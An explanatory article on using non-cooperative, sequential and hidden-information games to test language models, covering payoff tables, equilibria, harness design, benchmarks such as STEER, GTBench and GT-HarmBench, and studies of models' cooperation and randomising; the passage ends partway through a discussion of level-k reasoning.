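# Testing language models with games: what non-cooperative, sequential and hidden-information games measure

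## How a game becomes a test for a language model

Researchers measure the abilities of large language models by having them play games. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text how to continue the text it receives. Test games range from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses once between two options, to chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. In all of them, a player's result depends partly on what the other players do, so choosing well requires some idea of what they will do.

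The vocabulary for describing these games comes from game theory, the formal study of decisions that affect one another.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every outcome. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, counting anything the player values, not only money. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) uses the example of an internet provider and a possible customer. The provider chooses high or low quality, and high quality costs more to supply. The customer chooses whether to buy. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the provider's payoff comes first and the customer's second.

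| | Customer buys | Customer does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Provider chooses Low** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the customer buys, the provider gets 2 from High and 3 from Low, so Low is the provider's best response, meaning the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does. If the customer does not buy, Low is still better, by 1 to 0. Low therefore dominates High, which means that it gives the provider a higher payoff whatever the customer does. The customer has no dominating option. Buying is the best response to High (2 against 1) and not buying is the best response to Low (1 against 0), so the customer has to predict what the provider will do. The provider's payoffs show that it will choose Low, so the customer should not buy. Each then gets 1, although High and a sale would have given each of them 2.

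That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. The exploitability of a set of strategies is the total that players could gain by switching to best responses, and at an equilibrium it is zero. As the example shows, an equilibrium can be bad for every player. A game can also have several equilibria. Turocy and von Stengel then give the customer a right to cancel, which cuts the provider's payoff from selling low quality from 3 to 1. High is now the provider's best response to a customer who buys, and High with a sale becomes an equilibrium. The old equilibrium survives, because Low and not buying are still best responses to each other. A tester who wanted to mark one outcome of this version as the right answer would need a reason beyond the definition of equilibrium.

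Some games have no equilibrium in which each player settles on one action. In another of Turocy and von Stengel's examples, a software vendor decides whether to inspect a customer, who decides whether to break the licence. If the customer complies, the customer gets 0, and the vendor gets 0 without an inspection and −1 with one. If the customer cheats, the customer gets 10 and the vendor −10 without an inspection, and the customer gets −90 and the vendor −6 with one. If the vendor never inspects, the customer should cheat; if the customer cheats, the vendor should inspect; if the vendor always inspects, the customer should comply, and then the vendor should not inspect. The equilibrium of this game uses mixed strategies, in which players choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities. When the vendor inspects 10% of the time, cheating earns the customer 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0 on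 average, the same as complying. When the customer cheats 20% of the time, the vendor averages −2 with or without an inspection. These strategies form an equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities depend on the *other* player's payoffs. If the customer's loss rises from 90 to 190, the equilibrium rate of cheating stays at 20%, but the rate of inspection falls to 5%. One answer of "inspect" from a model is neither right nor wrong as equilibrium play, so a test needs many answers to measure how often the model inspects.

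Good play can also be judged by standards other than equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy is sound when the other players follow theirs too, but a different strategy may do better against a weaker opponent. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) told the model that it faced a naive opponent, one who treats everyone else's choices as random, and scored it on whether it found the best response. In the inspection game, a naive customer would expect an average of −40 from cheating and so would always comply. The vendor's best response is then never to inspect, whereas in equilibrium the vendor inspects one time in ten.

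### Agreements, timing and information

All the games so far are non-cooperative, which means that the players cannot make binding agreements. The economist Karl-Göran Mäler defined the term this way in his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize to Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In Turocy and von Stengel's story, the provider and the customer would both gladly sign a contract for high quality, but nobody can specify the quality level in a form that anyone could verify. Players in a non-cooperative game need not be hostile and may still cooperate, but only when it serves each of them. Econlib's biography of Nash calls such cooperation self-enforced. Cooperative game theory assumes that agreements can be enforced and studies what each possible coalition could obtain, such as which parties in a parliament could form a majority.

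The order of moves can matter as much as the payoffs. In a simultaneous game, the players choose without knowing each other's choice. In a sequential game, they take turns, and later players see some or all of the earlier moves. If the provider commits to a quality level first, in full view of the customer, and the payoffs in the table stay the same, the customer will buy after High and refuse after Low. The provider can foresee this, so it expects a payoff of 2 from High and 1 from Low, and picks High. This reverses the outcome of the simultaneous game. Solving a game from its last moves to its first is called backward induction. A strategy in a sequential game is a complete plan rather than a single action, such as "buy if the quality is high, refuse if it is low", and it covers even situations that never come up.

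In a repeated game, players play the same game for several rounds and can see the results of earlier rounds. Repetition can make cooperation rational when a player's fear of future punishment outweighs the immediate gain from taking advantage of the other player. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, whose payoffs match the table above except in the top right cell, where the second player gets 3 instead of 1. Defecting is then each player's dominating option, but if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

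In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Two-player poker is zero-sum if the house takes no cut, because every chip that one player wins comes from the other. Games without this property are general-sum. The quality game is general-sum because the two payoffs add up to 4 in one cell and to 1 in another. Its players can gain together, although their interests also conflict.

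Games also differ in what the players know. Chess has perfect information because players take turns and know every move made so far. Poker has imperfect information because players cannot see their opponents' cards. Simultaneous games also have imperfect information, since neither player can see the other's move. In a game of incomplete information, a player does not know the others' payoffs or what type of player they are. Mäler's example was a government that wants to deregulate a firm without knowing the firm's costs, which its managers do know. Harsanyi showed in the late 1960s how to extend equilibrium analysis to such cases. The term hidden information covers both imperfect and incomplete information, and many games combine them. In Werewolf, two players are secretly werewolves who know each other, while the villagers do not know who is on their side.

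### From rules to prompt to move

A payoff table or a chessboard reaches a language model as text, and something has to do the translating. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, call the code around a model the harness. It builds the prompt, which is the text that the model receives, and it processes the answer. In a test game it usually acts as referee and scorekeeper as well. For the quality game, with the model as provider, a prompt could run like this:

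> You and another player each make one choice, at the same time. You choose High or Low. The other player chooses Buy or Pass. If you choose High and they choose Buy, you get 2 points and they get 2. If you choose High and they choose Pass, you get 0 and they get 1. If you choose Low and they choose Buy, you get 3 and they get 0. If you choose Low and they choose Pass, you get 1 and they get 1. Get as many points as you can. Answer with one word: High or Low.

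The harness searches the model's reply for "High" or "Low", takes the other player's choice from a second model, a person or a fixed rule, then looks up the payoffs and records them. If the game has another round, the harness adds a line to the prompt on what both players did and earned, and sends the whole prompt again, because a model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), by Elif Akata and colleagues, used this loop for ten rounds at a time, with the rules, the history and a request for one choice in every prompt.

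Larger games need the same parts. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which models play chess, poker and Werewolf against one another. The chess prompt gives the current position in a standard one-line code, the list of moves so far, and the colour that the model is playing. It tells the model to play its strongest move, to reason step by step, and to finish with the move in ordinary chess notation after the words "Final Answer". A perfect player would need only the position, but the designers added the move list because some earlier models had trouble reading the code. They included the instruction to play the strongest move because a model might otherwise reasonably take the task to be a friendly or entertaining game. Stating a payoff in a prompt does not by itself commit the model to pursuing it, so the prompt must also state the goal.

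In games with hidden information, the harness must also control what each model sees. In Game Arena's Werewolf, the game's log records who may see each event, and each model receives only the events open to its role. Each reply has two parts, one for private reasoning and one for the public message, vote or other action, so that a werewolf's planning stays out of the village debate.

The last step is to turn a reply into a legal move, and methods vary a good deal. Game Arena's chess harness does not list the legal moves. After an illegal move, it tells the model only that the move was illegal, and a model that fails four times in a row on the same turn loses the game. In poker, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check, or a fold if there is a bet to answer. The template in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) lists every legal option and has the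 model copy one of them exactly into a boxed answer. Gandhi and colleagues let the model reason freely, then restricted its output to valid actions so that it could not choose an illegal one. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, a November 2026 study in which models play video games from screenshots, describes a more forgiving parser. It searches the reply for the name of any known action, then for common synonyms, and plays the first action on the list if both searches fail. Depending on the test, an unreadable reply can therefore lose a model a whole game of chess or one hand of poker, or be treated as a deliberate move in a video game.

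### From single-game systems to general models

Researchers used games to measure artificial intelligence long before language models could play them. IBM's Deep Blue won a landmark chess victory in the 1990s, and DeepMind's AlphaGo won one in Go two decades later. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2018, reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Poker required other methods because of its hidden cards, and Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals in the two-player game. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) played Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces.

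These systems were specialists. Even AlphaZero, which used one learning method for three games, had to learn each game separately. For Gandhi and colleagues, this is the central difference from people, who can adapt at once if a chess game changes a rule for the knight or makes the lowest score the aim. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 for the negotiation game Diplomacy, was a partial exception because it conversed with human players in ordinary language. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) reports that it ranked in the top 10% of participants online. But a separate planning program worked out most of its strategy, and the language model mainly turned the plans into dialogue. Cicero would have needed retraining if the rules had changed.

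A general language model needs only a prompt to play a game, not training for that game, so researchers could easily try one model on many games. In 2022, Gati Aher and colleagues ran the ultimatum game on language models. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. More papers followed in 2023. John Horton used the dictator game, in which the second player cannot reject the split. Fulin Guo's *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) paired the ultimatum game with five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Steve Phelps and Yvan Russell studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker studied the dictator game and the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Akata's group studied a range of repeated two-player games, and the later journal version by Akata, Schulz and colleagues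 added human opponents. Gandhi's group wrote 35 small payoff tables, five for each of seven familiar types of game, and another 30 games with two stages.

Researchers then assembled collections of games. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists five, including GTBench, with ten strategic tasks, and TMGBench, with 144 different two-player, two-action games. Feng and colleagues warn that the classic games may well be in models' training text. Some researchers now prefer games that a program generates afresh, so that no model can have memorised the solution.

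Researchers have tested language models with games for different reasons. Guo presented GPT as a possible tool for social science, and Horton asked whether models could stand in for human subjects in economic experiments, where the interesting result is a choice like a person's, even if it is generous or mistaken. Gandhi's group and the builders of Game Arena wanted to know how well a model can play.

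## Deciding what the score should be evidence of

A model that cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has given a useful result to an economist looking for human-like choices, but an engineer testing for skill would count it as an error. A tester therefore has to decide what the score is for before choosing a game. The wording of the goal, the opponents and the scoring rule all depend on that decision.

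### What the reasons for using games justify

Many games have answers that a tester can compute, such as the vendor's equilibrium rate in the inspection game, so nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds good. Google cited games' clear outcomes as a reason for launching Game Arena in 2025. Its announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, contrasted games with tests in which people rate a model's answers and the result depends partly on the raters' tastes.

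The tester still has to choose the standard for good play. The quality game with a right to cancel has two equilibria, and the vendor's best response to a naive customer differs from its equilibrium strategy. Testers can also compute the standard incorrectly. The first release of the benchmark in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used a wrong equilibrium as its target. Even a clear loss can have more than one explanation, since a model may lose at chess because it plans badly or because it misreads the position.

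A tester can also adjust the difficulty, which matters because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates new card games, and measured each game on five kinds of complexity. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as large on the eight hardest games as on all fifty, or 1.35 times after adjusting for the games' different stakes. Harder games therefore separate models better, but this result doesn't show which ability separates them, since a harder game may have longer rules as well as deeper strategy.

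An opponent also reacts to the model's moves. A stronger opponent makes chess harder without changing the rules, and a memorised line of play stops helping once the opponent departs from it. Neither is true of a single payoff table with one choice, whose solution may be in the training text. A score against a live opponent also depends partly on that opponent. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) cites negotiation tests by Davidson and colleagues in which even strong models had trouble keeping a stable strategy when the opponent changed.

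The remaining, practical reason is that models now trade and bargain for people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold goods for the company's San Francisco employees for a week. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reported in July that software agents are also negotiating supplier contracts. These uses make strategic behaviour worth measuring, but they don't show that any particular game measures it well. An agent in Anthropic's market had to work out what its employee wanted, whereas the prompt in a test game usually includes the payoffs. Google calls the thinking that games require analogous to that needed in science and business, but this is a hypothesis that only tests of transfer to other tasks can support.

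### The parts of strategic reasoning

"Strategic reasoning" covers several abilities, and a model can have some without others. To reason its way to the right choice as the customer in the original quality game, a model has to read the payoffs, spot the provider's dominating option, predict that the provider will choose it, and pick the best response. A model that wrongly buys may have failed at any of these steps.

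*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) presents such dependencies as a graph. The customer's reasoning is an example of iterated removal of dominated strategies, which means crossing out any option that another option always beats, then doing the same in the smaller game that remains. In the graph, this depends on reading a payoff table, finding a best response, spotting dominated options, and understanding that someone else may hold a false belief. Longer games and games with hidden information add further demands. The table lists each ability with a game that requires it and another possible explanation for the result.

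| Ability | A game that requires it | A rival explanation of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading payoffs | Any payoff table, with questions about its cells | Failure: the model could not follow the table's layout but would have understood the same game in words |
| Best-responding | A one-shot game in which the prompt states the other player's choice | Success: the model picked the row with the largest number, which happened to be right |
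| Predicting others | The quality game, from the customer's side | Success: the model was merely cautious, since not buying guarantees 1 and buying risks 0 |
| Looking ahead | Tic-tac-toe, or a bargaining game with several stages | Success: the model recalled a published solution |
| Inferring hidden facts | Poker or Werewolf | Success: the model had good cards, or talked well |
| Concealing | Bluffing in poker, or playing a werewolf | Failure: the model could have misled the others but was unwilling to |
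| Randomising | The inspection game, over many rounds | Success: the model had the right frequencies but a predictable order |

A tester can often check a rival explanation directly. In the quality game, the tester only needs to change the provider's payoffs so that High dominates Low. A customer that predicts the provider's choice will then buy, while a merely cautious one will still refuse.

A test of randomising should check the order of a model's choices as well as their frequency. Suppose a customer cheats in exactly every fifth round. Its overall rate of 20% matches the equilibrium, so a tester who only counts choices will give it full marks. But a vendor who spots the pattern can inspect only in those rounds. The customer then loses 90 every fifth round, an average of 18 per round, and the vendor's average loss falls from 2 to 1.2. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026)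 separates three things that a single score can combine: matching the overall frequencies of a strategy, recognising the strategy, and carrying out the rule that links one move to the next.

Asking a model questions before play can show whether it understands the rules. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) disguised a prisoner's dilemma as an investment game. If both players chose the green project, each got 5 points; if both chose blue, each got 3; and if they chose differently, the one who chose blue got 7 and the other got 2. Every model answered every question about the rules correctly before playing. But a model that understands the rules may not use the payoffs as game theory assumes. Multiplying all payoffs by ten leaves every best response unchanged, yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that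 the scale of the payoffs changed how much models cooperated, and that the effect differed by model and language.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers study things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applied it to language models. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Most of the articles defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

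Construct validity includes several narrower questions. Content validity is whether a test covers the whole ability it is meant to measure. A set of board games with no hidden information leaves out bluffing, so it cannot support a claim about strategic reasoning in general. Discriminant validity is whether a score tracks only the intended ability. If models' poker scores rise and fall with their arithmetic scores, the poker test may mostly measure arithmetic. Predictive validity is whether the score predicts later performance.

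Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately and controlling for skills that the test requires but isn't meant to measure. Before a game, a tester could give the model a trivial decision in the same answer format. If the model fails, it has shown a formatting problem, and its later losses provide little evidence about its strategy.

Which skills are unwanted depends on the claim the score is meant to support. *GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves out role-playing games such as Werewolf because a model might succeed through talk with little concrete reasoning. Sun and colleagues make the related point that richer games are not always harder for language models, because inference from the text can sometimes replace calculation. But Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, supports adding Werewolf because it involves communication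 and negotiation, which AI assistants will need. The two positions are compatible because winning at Werewolf is reasonable evidence that a model can persuade a group but weak evidence that it can draw careful inferences from votes.

### Capability and disposition

A capability is what a model can do, and a disposition, which researchers also call a propensity, is what it tends to do. The propensities that Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) chose to test in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* include cooperativeness (a preference for good joint outcomes), competitiveness (a preference for coming out ahead of others) and altruism (valuing other players' gains).

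Any of these can change which action is best. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Suppose a player values each point for the other player at *w* points of its own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2*w* and defecting is worth 3. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 3*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. Cooperating is better in both cases if *w* is more than one half. A single cooperative choice therefore doesn't show whether a model failed to see that defecting earns more points, or saw this and cared enough about the other player to cooperate anyway.

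*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent chooses between answering its own question, which earns it 0.35, and paying a fee to uncover a danger facing another agent. Uncovering the danger earns the pair a team reward of 1, and the agent receives a share of it. With a fee of 0.10 and a share of 40%, helping earns the agent 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, so the agent earns more by answering its own question, although the pair earns more if it helps. At this fee, the agent also earns more by helping once its share exceeds 45%.

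Malenfant varied the fee and the share, and tested whether the models knew which action would earn them more points. Four of the five models were right every time and the fifth was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol acted on this knowledge, never helping when its share was just below the break-even point and always helping when it was just above. But Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lost it points, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. Misread payoffs cannot explain these choices. In some of their written reasons, the models acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. Malenfant treats understanding the payoffs, following the assigned goal and being willing to cooperate as three separate properties.

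A disposition can also vary with the setting, so the 97.9% shouldn't be taken as a fixed trait of the model. The results above come from a version with scripted partners. When Fable 5 played the full game with another agent, it uncovered the danger only 55.6% of the time even when it was free to do so, and 5.6% of the time at a fee of 0.15.

Even a very large study can leave open what a score is evidence of if it doesn't check whether the models understand the game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games. Their coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso attributes the spread in cooperation mainly to differences in how companies train their models. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more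 than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when the other player could no longer punish it. This is good evidence that it took the end of the game into account. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. It may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may not have reasoned back from the last round. Affonso acknowledges that the study's design can't rule out the second explanation.

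*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between capability and propensity mathematically. A standard model of test results gives the probability of success as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ converts any number into a probability. In this model, more ability never lowers the probability of success. A propensity can be too weak or too strong for a task, so the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ)), and rescales the result to peak at 1. In this formula θ is the strength of the propensity, and success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*.

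In one of their examples, a model that likes red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to cause a mistake. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will cause one. Cooperativeness works similarly in games. A player with a strong tendency to cooperate loses points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, while a player with too weak a tendency loses points in a long repeated game against someone who retaliates.

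Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured a propensity by using questions so easy that ability would not limit the result. A tester interested in capability can do the reverse and choose games in which social preferences make little difference. Zero-sum games are suitable because the players have no joint gain to pursue. A player that values each of its opponent's points at *w* of its own, where *w* is less than 1, ranks the outcomes of a zero-sum game as a selfish player would. But unwillingness to deceive can still affect play in a game like poker.

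### Three benchmarks, three right answers

The prisoner's dilemma appears in or fits into three well-known benchmarks, and each rewards something different.

STEER divides the field into 64 abilities, which Raman and colleagues call "elements of rationality". These range from addition and probability, through best response and backward induction, to decisions made on behalf of a group. They include only elements for which they could define a right answer. For example, a question about the dominant strategy in a prisoner's dilemma has one correct answer, which is to defect. Where theory doesn't settle on one answer, a question can specify the standard, for instance by asking for a Nash equilibrium strategy. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 24,500 multiple-choice questions covering 49 of the elements, and checked a tenth of the questions by hand.

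This design makes failures easier to locate. If a model cannot solve a game by removing dominated strategies, a tester can check its scores for reading tables and for best response. If a model succeeds on an advanced element but fails on a simpler one that the advanced element depends on, that suggests its success may depend on the wording. The drawback is that the model answers questions about games instead of playing them, so it may identify a dominant strategy when asked but not look for one during play.

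For GTBench, Duan and colleagues chose ten games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect-4, a three-card version of poker called Kuhn poker, a blind auction, a negotiation and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They classified each game by features such as hidden information and chance, and listed the abilities it draws on: board strategy, bidding, collaboration, bluffing and mathematics. Language models played one another and conventional programs, most of which searched ahead by simulating many possible continuations. In 2024, the language models almost always lost to these programs in games without chance or hidden information, but the models tested were as old as GPT-4.

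Half of GTBench's ten games draw on more than one of the listed abilities, so a low score on one of those is harder to interpret than a low score in STEER. GTBench also computes a model's score by subtracting the opponent's total from the model's and dividing by the sum of the two. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the conventional opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over five rounds with the payoffs used above, a model that always cooperates earns 10, as does its opponent, so it scores 0. A model that always defects earns 3 and then four 1s, for a total of 7, while its opponent earns 4, so it scores 3/11, or about 0.27. The rule therefore ranks the defector higher even though it earned fewer points. It suits a test of which player comes out ahead, but it is misleading as a measure of which model would earn more for its user.

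*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models choose the action that is better for everyone. Its 1,535 stories are based on entries in a catalogue of AI risks, and each has the structure of one of six two-player games. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Both states do better if they both limit the weapons than if neither does, but each does best when only the other limits them, so the story is a prisoner's dilemma. The benchmark counts a choice as correct if it leads to the highest total payoff, so the correct choice here is to cooperate by limiting the weapons.

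Playing against copies of themselves, the 15 models reached that outcome in 61% of cases overall and 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The ranking does not follow general ability. The small Llama 3.2 3B scored 72% overall, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 98% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. But a low score does not always indicate selfishness. In some of the six games, both players want to match each other's choice and fail because they guess differently. Success can also be superficial. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order of the options in the pure matching games, scores fell by 10.5 percentage points on average, so some of the earlier agreement had come from both copies favouring the same position in the list.

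Cobben and colleagues also presented the 490 prisoner's dilemmas as payoffs without a story. The models then chose the equilibrium action, defection, 91% of the time on average. Most of them can evidently find the dominant option, so inability is a poor explanation for their cooperation in the stories. The stories described the payoffs only in words. Adding the numbers to the stories raised equilibrium play by 7.7 points and reduced choices of the socially best action by 10.6 points in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Some of the cooperation therefore depended on the payoffs not being given as numbers.

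## Simultaneous games: testing payoff reasoning and predictions of others

In a simultaneous game, a model has no earlier move to react to, so its choice can depend only on the payoffs and on what it expects the other player to do. In the easiest of these games, one action is best whatever the other player does, so the model doesn't need to predict the other player's choice. Harder games require a player to be unpredictable, or to work out how far ahead the others are thinking.

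### Dominant actions

In the quality game, Low strictly dominated High because it always gave the provider a higher payoff. An action weakly dominates another if its payoff is never lower and sometimes higher. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains, a strictly dominated action is never a best response, so a model that picks one has made a mistake whatever it predicted the other players would do. But a weakly dominated action can be a best response to some behaviour, so a model that picks one may only have made an unusual prediction.

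*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on all 144 two-player, two-action games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. Both players have a dominant action in 36 of these games, and only one player does in another 72. In those 72, a tester can have the same model play each role and compare a choice that requires predicting the other player's action with one that doesn't.

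A correct answer to a dominance test is weaker evidence than a wrong one, because a model that only looks for the biggest number in its own payoff table will pass. A dominant action always contains that number, and it also has the highest average and the best worst case.

A tester can catch some of these shortcuts by adding a third action. Suppose the other player has two choices. Action A scores 4 against the first and 0 against the second, B scores the reverse, and C always scores 1. Neither A nor B dominates C alone, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, because it averages 2 against either choice. A model that looks for the safest action will choose C and fail. The tester should state in the prompt that the goal is the highest average score, because a player who badly wanted to avoid a zero could choose C on purpose.

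Generosity can also lead a model to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so a cleaner test of dominance reasoning keeps the other player's payoff the same whichever action the model picks.

Some games that seem to test prediction actually test whether a player can recognize a dominant strategy. The benchmark in *Rationality Check!* (2025) includes a contest in which two players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two-thirds of the average wins. With two players, the lower number always wins. If they choose 10 and 90, for example, the target is 33.3, so 10 wins. Choosing 0 is therefore never worse than choosing any other number, and a player can work this out without predicting the opponent's choice. Lee and Kader (2024) gave six models a two-player contest in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, and only OpenAI's o1-preview played almost like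 a fully rational player.

### Randomising

In some games, any action the opponent can predict is bad. The table below gives the row player's payoffs in a zero-sum game. The column player gets the same numbers with the sign reversed.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | 1 |

Suppose the row player chooses Top with probability *p*. Its average payoff is 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2 against Left and −*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p* against Right. The column player will choose whichever side leaves the row player with less, so the row player does best by making the two payoffs equal. Solving 5*p* − 2 = 1 − 2*p* gives *p* = 3/7, so the row player should play Top 3/7 of the time and Bottom 4/7.

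The column player does the same calculation with a probability *q* of choosing Left. The row player then gets an average of 4*q* − 1 from Top and 1 − 3*q* from Bottom, which are equal when *q* is 2/7. When both players mix this way, the row player gains an average of 1/7 per round, which is the value of the game.

A model can state these probabilities correctly and still play badly. If it always plays Bottom because 4/7 is more than 3/7, an opponent who notices will choose Left and take 2 from it every round. The order of its choices must also be unpredictable, as in the inspection game.

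The calculation is also easy to get wrong by intuition. If the prize of 3 rises to 10, the row player plays Top half as often in equilibrium, 3/14 of the time, because the column player's possible loss also rises to 10. A player relying on intuition might play Top more often instead.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested this temptation with a game that is not zero-sum, so that one player's prize could change without affecting the other's. The row player wants to match the column player (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and the column player wants to avoid a match. Foster set the row player's prize for Top and Left at 2, 4 or 8 times a base amount and kept all other payoffs fixed. Because the column player's payoffs never change, the row player should choose Top half the time at every prize. The column player should choose Left 1/2, 1/4 and then 1/8 of the time as the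 prize rises.

The six models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. All were recent, but none was its maker's largest. With reasoning turned on, all six went for their own prize, choosing Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies when that prize was highest. People behaved similarly in a 2001 experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which 96% chose Top.

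Ignorance of the theory doesn't explain this. In a random sample of replies that Foster read, Gemma and Qwen always worked out the equilibrium mix before arguing for a single action. In one reply, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would flip a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

That reply is partly defensible, because both actions have the same expected payoff if the opponent plays its equilibrium mix. Foster's prompt also described a one-time decision and didn't ask for randomness. The reply becomes a problem when many people use the same model, because an opponent who has played a few copies can predict the rest.

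Foster therefore also asked for randomness directly, in a task with no opponent and no prizes, by telling each model to choose one letter with a given probability, such as 1/3, and the other letter otherwise. When the two probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini chose the letter with the higher probability every time, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. A model that did this in the zero-sum game above would play Bottom every round.

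When the models were shown their own earlier choices, their frequencies came closer to the requested split, but the order of their choices became less random. Asked for an even split over ten decisions, five of the six models chose each letter about half the time, but they switched letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time, compared with about 50% for a fair coin. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while fair coins would produce about 12 such sequences out of 48.

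A random-number tool cut the models' average error in producing a given mix from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3. In the game itself, the models had to decide whether to use the tool. Haiku used it for nearly every decision, while Gemma used it for 7% of decisions at the two higher prizes. An opponent who had studied the choices of Gemma, Gemini, Qwen or Nemotron could still have earned about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff. Foster found no reliable gain against Haiku or Luna.

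These results also show how an average can mislead a tester. At the lowest prize, Gemma chose Top exactly 50% of the time, as equilibrium requires, but only because it chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies and Foster had listed Top first in half the prompts. Affonso reports that models approximate the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies, a similar game. That study also shuffled the order of the options, so a model that always chose the first one would have produced the same average. Separate results for each order would show whether this happened.

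To test only whether a model *decides* to randomise, a tester can supply the randomness. In Yang (2025), *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, models playing a game based on a Chinese horse-racing story could ask the system to make a random choice for them. Weaker models made predictable choices whatever the prompt. Stronger models randomised more, especially when they were told in the prompt that random play was the equilibrium, but they stopped when a weak opponent had a pattern they could exploit. Exploiting such a pattern is good play, so a test of randomising needs an opponent that can take advantage of predictable choices.

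### Guessing what others will guess

With more than two players, the two-thirds game tests how well a player predicts the others' guesses. Level-k reasoning is the usual way to describe how people play it. A level-0 player guesses at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects this and guesses two-thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player expects others to guess 33 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. A level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which shrinks towards 0 as *k* grows. Everyone guessing 0 is the equilibrium, because no player can then gain by changing their guess.

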